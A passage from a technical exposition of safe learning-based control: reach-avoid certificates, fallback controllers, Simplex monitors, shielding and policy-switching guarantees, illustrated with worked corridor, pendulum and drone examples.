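Let σ be the handover time, x_σ the state at handover, and p(x) the fallback's reach-avoid probability from state x. If σ is a stopping time and the run has neither reached the target nor failed by then, the strong Markov property gives a success probability of E[p(x_σ)]. If x_σ always lies in R, where p is at least 1 − ε, this probability is also at least 1 − ε. If x_σ lies in R only with probability 1 − η, the bound drops to (1 − η)(1 − ε).

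A high success rate from the mission's starting point or over random starts is not enough to certify the fallback, because the learned policy may hand over control in the worst state every time. In the corridor, the worst state is position 4, where the fallback succeeds with probability 0.751.

Malaniya and colleagues' proof uses the requirement at each fixed time k. They apply the fallback's certificate from whatever state the system is in at that time, which bounds the probability that the learned policy never acts again and the run still fails to converge. This step works because their certificate covers every state. They then let k grow, which accounts for all runs because the learned policy acts only finitely often. When there is a failure set, no certificate can cover every state, so a monitor has to keep the state inside R while the learned policy acts.

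Membership in R depends on the full state, including the speed. In Malaniya and colleagues' simulated pendulum, gravity accelerates the rod away from upright at 15 sin θ, where θ is its angle from the vertical, and the motor can counter with at most 6. If the rod is at rest more than about 24° from upright, a controller that only pushes towards upright can't recover, even at full torque. If the rod is already swinging towards upright, it might get there from the same angle. Some controllers also have a state of their own. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller adds up past errors, so the same vehicle in the same position may behave differently if that total is left over from an earlier run.

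### Reaching is not staying

The pendulum's goal set limits angular speed to 0.3 radians per second as well as restricting position, because a rod that swings through upright at full speed soon falls on the other side. Malaniya and colleagues count a pendulum trial as successful only if the rod is in the goal set at the final step. For their treasure-collecting robot, reaching the goal once has to be enough, because the robot moves at a constant 0.15 metres per second and cannot stop. A 100% success rate therefore means different things in the two tasks.

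The fallback may have to hold the system in the goal region for the rest of the mission. If the system reaches the goal but then drifts out, it may also leave the recoverable region, outside which no guarantee applies.

Surprisingly, the expected-distance bound does not rule this out. Imagine a robot with waypoints 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 metres from its goal and so on. At the waypoint 1/n metres away it moves on to the next one with probability 1 − 1/n. Otherwise a fault throws it back to a spot 1 metre away, a different spot for each n, and from there it goes directly to the next waypoint. The faults become rarer, and the expected distance satisfies

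E[d(xₜ)] ≤ 4d/(1 + dt)

from an initial distance d. The right-hand side is a class-KL function. But the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is infinite and the faults are independent, so with probability 1 the robot is thrown back infinitely often. It comes arbitrarily close to the goal and never settles.

This example fails even eventual convergence, the weakest-looking certificate, for every ε below 1. The certain bound implies the other two, but the expected-distance bound implies eventual convergence only under an extra condition, such as a finite sum β(d, 0) + β(d, 1) + β(d, 2) + … for each d. Malaniya and colleagues add such a condition when they want the system to settle. *An Excursion-Theoretic Approach to Stability of Discrete-Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2009) likewise treats almost-sure stability and stability in expectation as separate properties.

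When the sum is finite it also gives a number. Once the system is within r of the goal set, the probability that it is ever again farther away than a is at most

[β(r, 0) + β(r, 1) + β(r, 2) + …]/a.

For β(d, t) = d × 0.8ᵗ the sum is 5r, so a vehicle that has come within a centimetre goes beyond a metre again with probability at most 5%. If the distance itself is a supermartingale, as with the halving-and-doubling controller, the bound improves to 1%. The first bound is looser because it adds the risk at every step separately, which counts a long excursion many times.

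### Where the certificates come from

Most certificates for simple controllers start from a Lyapunov function V. A common condition under noise is

E[V(x′)] ≤ ρV(x) + c, with ρ < 1.

Applying this repeatedly gives E[V(xₜ)] ≤ ρᵗV(x₀) + c/(1 − ρ). If c = 0 and V is the distance to the goal set, this is the expected-distance bound. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that if c is positive, the state only settles into a neighbourhood of the target on average. In the linear example with normal noise, V(x) = x² gives ρ = 0.25 and c = 0.01, so the mean square of x ends up at no more than 0.0133.

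*Lyapunov Criterion for Stochastic Systems and Its Applications in Distributed Computation* (2019) credits Harold Kushner with the classic results for stochastic Lyapunov functions. It defines a system as stable in probability if, for any tolerance, the chance of ever exceeding that tolerance tends to zero as the starting state approaches the target. This definition is too vague for a handover because it does not specify how close the starting state must be.

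A reach-avoid supermartingale V provides a recoverable region for any ε. The earlier proof bounds the probability of failure from x by V(x)/M, so this probability is at most ε wherever V(x) ≤ εM. In the corridor, with V(i) = 3^(i − 2) and M = 27, the certified region for ε = 0.1 ends at position 2. The true region also includes position 3, where the robot fails with probability 0.062, but the upper bound from the certificate is 0.111, which exceeds ε.

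For linear systems, linear-quadratic design produces the controller and the Lyapunov function together. It chooses the feedback that minimises a quadratic cost summed over all future steps. The minimum cost from x is a quadratic function V(x), which falls at each step by the cost of that step. For example, the unstable system x′ = 1.2x + u with cost x² + u² per step has the optimal feedback u = −0.79x. This gives x′ = 0.41x, and V(x) = 1.95x² falls by 83% at every step.

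This certificate assumes that the thruster can deliver any force. If u must lie between −1 and 1, the formula holds only for |x| ≤ 1.26, which is the region V certifies directly. The same controller, with its output clipped to these limits, recovers from any |x| below 5. At x = 5 full thrust holds the system in place, since 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5, and beyond that no controller can bring it back. A designer who wants the larger region has to analyse the saturated controller separately.

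Verification tools can compute regions for controllers that switch between modes. Maderbacher and colleagues illustrate this with two connected water tanks that must never fill above 0.8 metres. Whenever the right-hand tank falls below 0.12 metres, it must be back at 0.3 metres within 30 time units. The baseline controller starts the inflow when the right-hand level falls below 0.35 metres and stops it when the left-hand level exceeds 0.7 metres. Their tool starts with a small box of water levels and expands it to cover every state the controller can lead to, until the set stops growing. If no state in this set violates the specification, the whole set is recoverable for unlimited time. Unlike the probabilistic region in the corridor, it is also invariant, meaning the system never leaves it under the baseline controller.

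### Is a good fallback as hard to build as the task?

Maderbacher and colleagues write that many papers on Simplex assume a verified baseline controller and a correct switching rule. They call these assumptions "very strong" and point out that assuming the baseline is verified, rather than verifying it, forfeits the guarantee the architecture was supposed to provide. Verification can also fail technically, because the computed set of reachable states is always somewhat too large, and the errors may accumulate until the set grows without bound.

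Malaniya and colleagues list the assumed fallback as a limitation of their work. Even a simple controller can need adjustment. In their pole-balancing task, the fallback has an extra rule that brakes with full force whenever the cart moves faster than 4.5 metres per second and is more than 0.75 metres from the centre.

The usual view is that a fallback only has to finish the task, not do it well. In Malaniya and colleagues' example, a robot earns 50 points for catching a moving treasure before driving to its goal. The network learns to catch the treasure, while the fallback ignores it and turns the robot towards the goal at a rate proportional to the robot's heading error. The treasure does not affect the robot's motion, so a proof for the fallback needs only the robot's position and heading. At 100 divisions per variable, that is a million cells. Including the treasure's position, velocity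 and availability would raise the number to 2 × 10¹⁴.

Classical methods often provide such controllers. In *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024) suggest PID control, sliding-mode control (which forces the state onto a chosen surface and holds it there) and funnel control (which keeps the error within a set margin). For systems without noise, they distinguish plain stabilisers, under which the state converges from every starting point, from uniform ones. A uniform stabiliser also ensures bounded overshoot and a common rate of convergence from any bounded set of starting points, and only this kind comes with a class-KL bound.

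The reply is convincing when performing well is the hard part, as with the treasure, but much weaker when the hard part is avoiding failure. A program that flies an aircraft through a forest at speed needs a fallback that can stop or turn away without hitting a tree, which may take most of the same skill.

Even an easy fallback may have a certified region too small to be useful. In the linear example, a learned policy that works well at x = 4 would have to hand over control at x = 1.26 if the designer has certified the fallback only up to that point. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce this problem by extending the region during operation. When the advanced controller proposes an action that would take the system outside the region, their method tries to prove that the baseline controller could recover from the resulting states. If it succeeds, it adds those states to the region.

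## Handing control to the fallback in time

A recoverable region helps only if the fallback gets control while the system is still in it. At every step, a monitor must decide whether to let the learned policy act again before it is known where the noise will push the system. The simplest case to analyse is a one-way handover, where the fallback takes over at most once and then keeps control until the run ends. Most real designs also return control to the learned policy, which requires a further argument.

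### The success probability of a handover

Let h(x) be the fallback's own reach-avoid probability from state x, so h is 1 in the goal set and 0 in the failure set. If the handover time σ is a stopping time, the whole run succeeds with probability

P(the learned policy reaches the goal safely before σ) + E[h(x_σ)],

where the average counts 0 for runs that end before any handover. The second term follows from the strong Markov property, as in the previous section. A run in which the learned policy acts forever without reaching the goal adds nothing to either term.

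In the corridor robot example, the fallback has h equal to 0.997, 0.985, 0.938 and 0.751 at positions 1 to 4. Now consider a learned policy that sprints. Each sprint moves the robot two positions towards the goal with probability 0.95 and two positions back with probability 0.05, and the robot stops if it reaches either end. If the robot sprints once from position 2 and then hands control to the fallback, it succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.751 ≈ 0.988, compared with 0.985 under the fallback alone.

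### How a small risk per step adds up

An obvious rule is to allow a learned action if it leaves the recoverable region with probability at most 0.1%. Over 200 steps, the probability of staying inside is then guaranteed to be only

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.819,

so the risk of leaving can reach 18%. If the fallback succeeds with probability at least 0.95 from every state in the region and takes over by step 200, the guarantee for the whole run is 0.819 × 0.95, or about 78%. Keeping the total risk of leaving to 1% would take a limit of 0.005% per step. If the learned policy may act indefinitely, no fixed positive limit is small enough.

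The 18% is a worst case that occurs only if the learned policy uses its full allowance at every step. A policy that stays deep inside the region uses almost none of this allowance. But the test does not stop a policy from staying at the edge for the whole run, and training may well have taught it to do so if the fastest route passes close to the hazard.

Testing h instead of the region doesn't help if the threshold is fixed. Suppose h is 0.99 at the current state, and the learned action keeps the system there with probability 0.99 and wrecks it otherwise. The expected next value of h is 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98, which passes a threshold of 0.95 every time. After 200 such steps, the system has a 13% chance of still being intact.

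### The value-preserving rule

The remedy is to compare the expected next value of h with its present value. The monitor allows the learned action at x only if

E[h(x′)] ≥ h(x),

where x′ is the next state under that action. Otherwise it hands over for good, and it hands over at step N at the latest. The whole run then succeeds with probability at least h(x₀), the fallback's own probability from the start.

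To prove this, let S be the first step at which the run hands over, reaches the goal or fails, so S ≤ N. Let Zₜ be h(xₜ) up to step S, and freeze it at h(x_S) afterwards. Before S the rule guarantees that the expected next value of Z is at least its present value, and after S nothing changes. Averaging over all runs, step by step, gives

E[Z_N] ≥ E[Z_{N−1}] ≥ … ≥ Z₀ = h(x₀).

By step N every run has stopped, so Z_N = h(x_S). This value is 1 if the run reached the goal, 0 if it failed, and h(x_σ) if it handed over. Its average is therefore the success probability in the handover formula, which completes the proof.

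The rule treats the sprinting robot as follows:

| Position | h | Expected next h after a sprint | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9971 | 0.9969 | No |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.988 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.938 | 0.947 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.751 | 0.936 | Yes |

From position 2, the combination succeeds with probability 0.9968 if the deadline is two steps away and about 0.9974 if it is far away. A region test would have ruled this combination out, because the recoverable region for a 95% guarantee ends at position 2 and a sprint from there leaves it with probability 5%. The value-preserving rule is stricter than the region test elsewhere. It forbids a step from position 1 to position 2, which stays inside the region but lowers h.

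The deadline is essential because a learned policy that always waits at position 2 would otherwise pass the test forever without reaching the target, like the thrifty but not equalizing policies of Chatterjee and colleagues. With a deadline, the waiting robot eventually hands control to the fallback and succeeds with probability 0.985. The deadline can be random, as long as it is certain to come.

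In practice h is rarely known exactly, but the proof also works with any lower bound on h that is at most 1 in the goal set and at most 0 in the failure set. If V is a reach-avoid supermartingale for the fallback, then 1 − V(x)/M is such a bound. The test becomes E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x), so the learned policy may act as long as the danger level V does not rise on average. It doesn't have to make V fall, because the fallback takes over at the deadline. With V(i) = 3^(i − 2) and M = 27, the sprint passes this test at all four positions, and the guarantee from position 2 is 96.3%.

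Numerical errors make the losses accumulate again. If the monitor overestimates E[h(x′)] by up to 0.001 at each step, the guarantee can weaken by 0.001 per step, or 0.2 over 200 steps. A monitor that estimates the average from samples or with a neural network needs a margin in its test to cover the error.

### Simplex monitors

Simplex designs avoid the calculation by using a region where the fallback is certain to succeed, under a model with no noise or only bounded noise. The monitor predicts the state one control period ahead and switches to the fallback if the prediction lies outside the region. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes this rule for a delivery robot that has to stay within a metre of its path. Since h is 1 throughout the region, an allowed action keeps it at 1, and no risk accumulates from step to step.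 However, the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, and it usually covers safety or stability rather than reaching a goal by a deadline.

Maderbacher and colleagues handle deadlines by translating a requirement such as "leave the kerb within 2 time units" into an automaton with a clock and treating the clock as part of the state. At the same position and speed, a racing car may be recoverable if it has just touched the kerb but not if its time has almost run out. At each control cycle, the monitor computes every state the car could reach under the learned command and checks whether all of them, clock included, lie in the known recoverable region.

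Computing the initial region for a racetrack took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. During the race, each check against the region took about 10 milliseconds, and each proof that enlarged the region took less than a second. The car needed the most proofs in its first lap, and the number later settled at around 40 per lap. Trying to add larger pieces to the region cut the number of extensions from 2,945 to 803. But larger pieces are harder to prove safe, and the fallback took over 268 times instead of 123. The model leaves out noise and lets the car change speed instantly, so these proofs would need changes to apply to a real racing car.

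In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (October 2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues moved almost all of the proving offline. Whether their fallback can bring a robot back to its path depends on how sharply the path bends, so they divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and computed a safe region for each. This took about 100 minutes per fallback controller on a laptop. While the robot drives, a monitor estimates which curvatures lie ahead and intersects only the regions for those ranges. This intersection contains the region that would be safe for every curvature and is often larger, so the learned policy keeps control for longer. Over 81,749 decisions on the real robot, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

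The monitor can also switch to either of two fallbacks, a slower one with a larger region or a faster one that recovers sooner. In simulations that matched the model, a fault reversed the steering for three seconds. Across 1,000 runs per configuration, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path, within the 1-metre limit.

### Shields and predictive filters

A shield blocks or replaces individual actions of the learned policy. For systems with finitely many states, software can compute a shield from a model and a specification. If the transitions are random, computing the shield requires their probabilities, and the shield can block every action whose risk of later failure exceeds a threshold. Because a fixed threshold limits the risk only at each step, risk accumulates over time as described above, unless the designer tightens the threshold over time or tracks the total risk.

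A safety filter instead solves an optimisation problem at every step to find a safe action as close as possible to the learned one. A predictive filter treats an action as safe if it can find a plan that leads from the resulting state to a set where a simple controller keeps the system safe. The filter needs a model good enough to plan with, and it guarantees safety as long as such a plan exists and the solver finds it in time. Jäger and colleagues point out that filters can fail because the solver's running time is hard to bound for many nonlinear systems, and because actuator limits may leave the problem with no solution. Small fluctuations near the boundary can also switch the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuators.

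Model predictive shielding replaces the optimisation with a simulation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) simulates one step of the learned policy followed by the backup policy, and allows the learned action only if the backup keeps the simulated system safe. One simulation is enough to check the action when the system has no noise, and no region has to be computed in advance, but noise makes the result vary from one simulation to the next.

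*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) deals with this by sampling many backup trajectories and fitting a box around the simulated states at each time step. A state counts as recoverable if all the boxes are safe and the last one lies in a region where a simple feedback controller can hold the system. The method needs a nominal model and the noise distribution. It guarantees that a recoverable state leads to another recoverable state with high probability, but Li and Bastani note that this does not ensure safety over an infinite horizon. In their experiments, they also reused boxes computed from one fixed starting state, which breaks even the one-step guarantee, but all the shielded runs were safe.

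### Statistical model predictive shielding

Bastani, Li and Xu (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, count successful simulations instead of using boxes. At each step the monitor runs K simulations, each taking one learned action and then up to a fixed number of backup steps. It allows the learned action only if every simulation reaches a known safe region without first leaving the safe states. Showing at confidence 1 − δ that the true risk is below ε requires (1 − ε)^K ≤ δ, the same condition as for any set of trials without failures. For ε = δ = 0.05, K must be at least 59.

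With a constant ε this is again a guarantee per step, and at 5% per step it is worthless over 200 steps. Bastani and colleagues therefore shrink the allowance. At step t, counted from 0, it is

εₜ = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²),

and they shrink δₜ in the same way. The sum of 1/(t + 1)² over all steps is π²/6, so the allowances add up to exactly ε however long the run lasts. The result is a true infinite-horizon guarantee: with confidence 1 − δ, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε. It requires bounded noise that the monitor can sample, a known model with smooth dynamics, and a start inside the safe region.

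The number of simulations then grows quickly. For ε = δ = 0.05, the first step needs 114 and the 200th about 18.5 million. If the designer knows that the mission lasts 200 steps and spreads the risk evenly, each step needs about 33,000. Bastani and colleagues measured 0.39 seconds per step for a simulated cart that balances a pole, using 59 simulations. At that speed, 33,000 would take more than three and a half minutes per step. Bastani and colleagues expect practical versions to use constant values and accept the weaker guarantee. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) criticises sampling-based shields for this reason and instead learns the unknown dynamics as a Gaussian process, a model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.

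Still, the 2021 method is much faster than its predecessor, which took 57 seconds per step for the same ε and δ. The number of samples needed grows with 1/ε² for fitting boxes, but only with 1/ε for counting successes.

In the experiments, the shielded policies were safe in all 100 runs of each task. A learned policy for steering a simulated bicycle between two obstacles was safe for most of each run but always had an accident eventually. The shield prevented the accidents, but in about half the runs the bicycle stopped and made no further progress, probably because an obstacle blocked the way. Some tests added Gaussian noise, which the theorem does not cover because the noise is unbounded, so the only evidence of safety in those tests is the trial results.

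The stationary bicycle shows why a safety guarantee is not a reach-avoid guarantee. A fallback that only brakes has h = 0 at every state from which it stops short of the goal. In the handover formula, handing over at such a state adds nothing to the success probability, and the value-preserving rule guarantees only a success probability of at least 0. The bound is useful only if the fallback drives on to the goal.

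### Switching by a sampled reach-avoid set

*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, March 2026) presents a method that does aim at a goal, but it reverses the usual roles by certifying a region for the learned policy and using the fallback outside it. The example is a simulated race in which one drone has to overtake another on the way to a gate without entering the air that the other pushes down. Their joint state has 12 variables. The fallback is a planner that simulates many random action sequences and favours those that score best, and it has no guarantee of its own.

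The certified region is built from 158 pairs of nearby starting states. Both states in a pair follow the same sequence of learned actions, and the largest drift between paired trajectories at each time sets a safety margin. A state belongs to the region if its simulated trajectory still reaches the target and avoids the failure set after this margin is subtracted.

If the drone is outside the region, the monitor tries to certify a smaller extension to it. It finds the nearest point on the region's boundary, draws a ball around that point and simulates the learned policy from 158 random states in the ball. If a simulation fails, the monitor shrinks the ball to exclude that state and samples again. Once all 158 simulations succeed, the ball counts as certified. If the drone is in neither the region nor the ball, the planner steers it towards the nearest certified state.

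Both certificates allow an error of 10% at 99.9% confidence. For a ball of fixed size, the 10% figure is cautious, since 158 successes out of 158 already limit the share of bad states to 4.3% at that confidence. For the large region, the 10% is a share of all sampled states. If the region covers only a fifth of them, up to half the states in it could be bad without violating the bound.

A deeper problem is that the race has no random disturbances, so the learned policy either succeeds or fails from any given state. The 10% therefore applies to randomly drawn states, not to the states the controllers lead the drone to. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not cover the closed loop, and they use the certificates to guide switching.

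They work well as a guide. From 500 starting states, the combination had a higher success rate than the learned policy alone, the planner alone, or the planner with a safety filter. The combination is not yet fast enough for flight. The control period is 100 milliseconds, but a full decision took 126 milliseconds on average on a powerful workstation, and the planner's steps took 158.

### Detection delay

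All these rules assume that the handover takes effect immediately. The unstable system from the previous section, x′ = 1.2x + u with u between −1 and 1, shows what a delay costs. Its clipped fallback recovers from any |x| below 5. If the learned policy pushes outwards at full force for k more steps before the fallback takes over, a state x ≥ 0 becomes 1.2ᵏ(x + 5) − 5. To keep this below 5, the monitor has to start the handover while

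x < 10/1.2ᵏ − 5.

The limit falls from 5 to 3.33 with a delay of one step, to 1.94 with two, and to 0.79 with three. With a delay of four steps, even a start at 0 is not safe.

Part of the delay comes from computing. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, note that the response times of neural networks on ordinary operating systems vary widely. They run the network in one isolated part of the computer and the monitor and fallback in another with predictable timing, so the fallback can also take over when the network's output is late. The designer still has to measure the delay through the whole system and allow for it.

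The rest comes from physics that the model leaves out. In Jäger and colleagues' 2026 experiments, looking one step ahead was enough in the matched simulation, but the real robot strayed up to 11.4 metres from its path. Looking 5 steps ahead cut this to 2.3 metres, 10 steps to 1.1 and 15 steps to 0.68, which met the 1-metre limit in every configuration. They then used 12 steps with a neural network that had learned from a human driver. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path, and the fallback stepped in briefly about once per run. Since they chose the number of steps by trial, the evidence for safety on the real robot comes from these tests. They suggest including wheel slip and actuator delays in the offline proof instead.

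### Errors in the estimated state

Sensors give the monitor only an estimate of the state. If the estimate of x in the example above can be off by 0.5, the limit with a one-step delay drops from 3.33 to 2.83. The fallback uses the same estimate, so its certificate must also hold when the estimate is wrong. Li and Bastani suggest treating estimation error as part of the noise, which works if the designer knows the error's distribution.

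Jäger and colleagues estimate the curvature ahead by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path. Fitting to a long stretch of points smooths out measurement noise but can miss a sharp bend, so the monitor may use a region that is too large. A short stretch catches the bend but also reacts to noise and triggers needless handovers.

Under the value-preserving rule, handing over too late can break the guarantee, but handing over too early never does, because the proof holds for any handover up to the first forbidden action. A designer who cares only about the bound should therefore accept false alarms, but in a one-way arrangement each false alarm means losing the learned policy's advantage for the rest of the run.

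### Monitors that are too cautious

That loss of performance can be large. In Li and Bastani's hardest task, steering a vehicle around obstacles, shielding lowered the probability of reaching the goal by about 20%. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, report that an earlier design for self-driving cars, whose only intervention was a full stop, could degrade performance substantially even when the learned components made no mistakes.

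Their remedy is to ask the learned layer for a second proposal. If the safety layer rejects an action, it sends back the violated constraint, and the learned layer computes a new action. The safety layer checks the new action with the same verified test and overrides it only if it also fails. Safety is unaffected, because every action that reaches the vehicle has either passed the test or come from the verified fallback. The designer has to count the time taken by the second attempt as part of the delay.

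Banerjee, Biswas and Rahmani (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, improve the recovery instead. Their planner searches a limited number of steps ahead for safe recovery paths and chooses among them using the learned policy's estimate of long-term reward. They prove that the reward lost during recovery shrinks exponentially as the planner searches further ahead. However, the search adds computation during recovery, when delays are most harmful.

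## Switching back and forth between policies

Unlike a one-way handover, switching back and forth can combine two policies that are each reliable into one that never reaches the goal.

### A loop between two good policies

Consider a system with two undecided states, 1 and 2, as well as a goal and a failure state. Two policies, f and g, act as follows:

| Policy | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
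| f | Moves to state 2 | Reaches the goal with probability 0.9, otherwise fails |
| g | Reaches the goal with probability 0.9, otherwise fails | Moves to state 1 |

Each policy alone succeeds with probability 0.9 from either state. Suppose a supervisor, the program that decides which policy is in control, uses f in state 1 and g in state 2. The system then alternates between the two states forever. It never fails, but its reach-avoid probability is 0 because it never reaches the goal. If the supervisor instead uses g in state 1 and f in state 2, the system attempts to reach the goal immediately and succeeds with probability 0.9.

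A supervisor cannot predict the loop from the success probabilities, because both policies have the value 0.9 in both states. Even a supervisor that always picks a policy with the highest value may loop, since the policies are always tied.

Such a supervisor still preserves the avoidance half of the guarantee. Let H(x) be the highest success probability of any policy in the set from state x. Under the policy that attains it, the expected next value of H is at least H(x), so 1 − H never rises on average. Since 1 − H is non-negative and equals 1 in the failure set, the run fails with probability at most 1 − H(x₀). Proving that the run also reaches the goal would require H to approach 1, but in the loop H stays at 0.9.

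Both policies are optimal here, because no policy can succeed with probability above 0.9. Mixing optimal policies is harmless in some other problems. *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes* (Ortner, 2005) proves that in a unichain process, any state-by-state combination of policies with the best long-run average reward also has the best long-run average reward. "Unichain" means that under every stationary policy, the system eventually settles into the same set of states wherever it starts. A system that can end in either the goal or the failure set, and then stays there, is not unichain.

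### Following the best policy for the time remaining

The problem disappears if there is a deadline and the supervisor, with n steps left, follows whichever policy has the highest probability of success within n steps from the current state. This rule, called policy switching, comes from *Parallel Rollout for Online Solution of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chang, Givan and Chong, 2004). *On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Chang, 2022) restates that paper's theorem for total reward over a finite horizon: from every state, the switching rule does at least as well as every policy in the set.

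For reach-avoid probabilities, the proof is a short induction. Let pₙⁱ(x) be the probability that policy i succeeds within n steps from x, let mₙ(x) be the largest of these over all i, and let sₙ(x) be the probability that the switching rule succeeds. With no steps left, all three are 1 in the goal set and 0 elsewhere. Now suppose that sₙ₋₁ ≥ mₙ₋₁ at every state. At an undecided state x, the rule picks some policy i with pₙⁱ(x) = mₙ(x), and the next state x′ follows from that policy's action. Therefore

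sₙ(x) = E[sₙ₋₁(x′)] ≥ E[mₙ₋₁(x′)] ≥ E[pₙ₋₁ⁱ(x′)] = pₙⁱ(x) = mₙ(x).

In the loop example with ten steps allowed, the policies tie until the last step, so the system may go back and forth nine times. With one step left, f has the value 0 in state 1 and 0.9 in state 2, and g has the reverse. The supervisor therefore picks the policy that tries for the goal, and the run succeeds with probability 0.9. This requires a fixed deadline. A rolling-horizon controller replans at each step for the same number of steps ahead. If it looks two or more steps ahead without discounting, it faces the same tie every time and may loop forever.

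Switching can do much better than any single policy. Suppose a crossing has two legs. Policy A survives the first leg with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.6, and policy B survives the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.95. Each policy alone succeeds with probability 0.57. Now suppose a supervisor always runs the policy that is more likely to succeed from the current state. A and B tie at the start. If the supervisor starts with A, it switches to B at the midpoint and succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. If it starts with B, it never switches and succeeds with probability only 0.57. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) gives similar examples in which tie-breaking determines whether switching helps.

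They also show that switching can fall far short of the best possible policy. The corridor robot illustrates why. Sprinting at every step succeeds with probability 0.9974 from positions 1 and 2 and with probability 0.9475 from positions 3 and 4. This beats ordinary steps from every position, so with a long horizon the rule always sprints. At position 3, however, one ordinary step followed by sprints would succeed with probability

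0.8 × 0.9974 + 0.2 × 0.9475 ≈ 0.987.

The rule misses this because it values each policy as if that policy would stay in control to the end. Parallel rollout, the other method in the 2004 paper, evaluates each action on the assumption that the best policy takes over afterwards, then picks the action with the highest expected value. At position 3 it takes the ordinary step. Parallel rollout needs a model of the next state, while policy switching needs only an estimate of each policy's value from the present state.

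### Errors in the values and a margin for switching

In practice, the supervisor has only estimates. If each estimate is off by at most δ, the chosen policy may be worse than the best by up to 2δ at every step, and the same induction shows that the guarantee weakens by at most 2δn over n steps. To limit the loss to 0.02 over 200 steps, δ must be at most 0.00005. For a policy that succeeds 95% of the time, just reducing the standard error to that size takes about 19 million simulated runs from a single state.

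Hussing and colleagues prove a corresponding result for rewards and use it in a learning algorithm. They tested a simplified version of the algorithm on a simulated robot arm, combining pairs of policies trained for other tasks. The algorithm did at least as well as the better policy in every case, and it sometimes completed a task that neither policy could complete alone. In other cases it raised the reward without completing the task.

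A margin stops the errors from accumulating. If the supervisor switches only when another policy's estimate is more than 2δ higher than the current policy's, no switch lowers the true value. The active policy's value for the remaining steps stays constant on average between switches and can only rise at a switch, so the run is at least as likely to succeed as if it had kept its initial policy.

A margin also removes the need for a deadline. Suppose each switch must raise the true infinite-horizon success probability by at least m. The active policy's value starts at v and can't exceed 1, so the expected number of switches is at most (1 − v)/m. For v = 0.9 and m = 0.01, that is ten. The run still succeeds with probability at least v. A supervisor that stops switching after N switches would succeed with at least this probability, because its last policy keeps control and achieves its full value.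 The real run differs only if it makes more than N switches, and the probability of that goes to zero as N grows. In the loop example, neither policy is ever better by m, so the supervisor never switches.

Discounting is another way to break ties. Chang, in *Stochastic Iterative Approximation for Parallel Rollout and Policy Switching* (2008), shows that over an infinite horizon with a discount factor γ below 1, following the policy with the best discounted value in the current state is at least as good as following any single policy in the set. With a reward of 1 for arriving, f is worth 0.9γ² in state 1 and g is worth 0.9γ, so the supervisor chooses g and avoids the loop. However, when the values are estimated, Chang's bound allows a loss of up to (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² times the largest mismatch between an estimate and its own one-step update. With γ = 0.99 this factor is 19,900, so a mismatch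 of 0.00001 allows a loss of about 0.2.

### Joining certificates

The exact success probabilities are seldom available, but each policy may have a reach-avoid supermartingale. Suppose that policy i has the certificate Vᵢ, with the same failure level M and expected decrease ε for all policies. The supervisor may switch from policy i to policy j at a state x only if

Vⱼ(x) ≤ Vᵢ(x).

The danger level of the active policy then falls by at least ε per step on average, whether or not a switch takes place:

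E[V_new(x′)] ≤ E[V_old(x′)] ≤ V_old(x) − ε.

The earlier proof used only this decrease and the boundary values, so it applies unchanged. If the run starts with a danger level of at most 1, it succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/M, and it ends within 1/ε steps on average, which rules out the loop.

The two-state example shows how, with M = 9.8 and ε = 0.01. A certificate for f is 0 at the goal, 9.8 at failure, 0.99 in state 2 and 1 in state 1. The one for g has the last two values swapped. Each proves a success probability of 89.8%. When f brings the system to state 2, the danger level is 0.99. Switching to g there would raise it to 1, so the condition forbids the switch. Switching from f to g in state 1 lowers the level from 1 to 0.99, so it is allowed. The two switches change the level differently because the certificates' values depend on the number of steps to the goal as well as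 the risk.

The supervisor can also follow whichever policy has the lowest certificate at the current state. The minimum of the certificates is then a reach-avoid supermartingale for the combined policy, and it covers every starting state that at least one of the original certificates covers. With the certificates that Abate and colleagues build from discounted values, the policy with the lowest certificate is the one with the highest value, so the choice agrees with Chang's rule.

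Certificates from separate proofs often have different failure levels, so comparing their values directly is meaningless. Dividing each certificate Vᵢ by its own failure level Mᵢ makes them comparable, because Vᵢ(x)/Mᵢ is an upper bound on policy i's probability of failing from x.

The condition is strict, and certificates trained separately will often violate it. Suppose instead that a switch may raise the danger level by a factor of up to 1.2, and that there are at most N switches. Multiply the current level by 1.2 once for every switch that remains. At a switch the level grows by at most 1.2 while one of these factors drops out, so the product never rises on average. It starts at 1.2ᴺ times the original level and is at least M if the run fails. The bound on the failure probability is therefore 1.2ᴺ times the original bound. A 2% bound becomes

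2% × 1.2⁵ ≈ 5%

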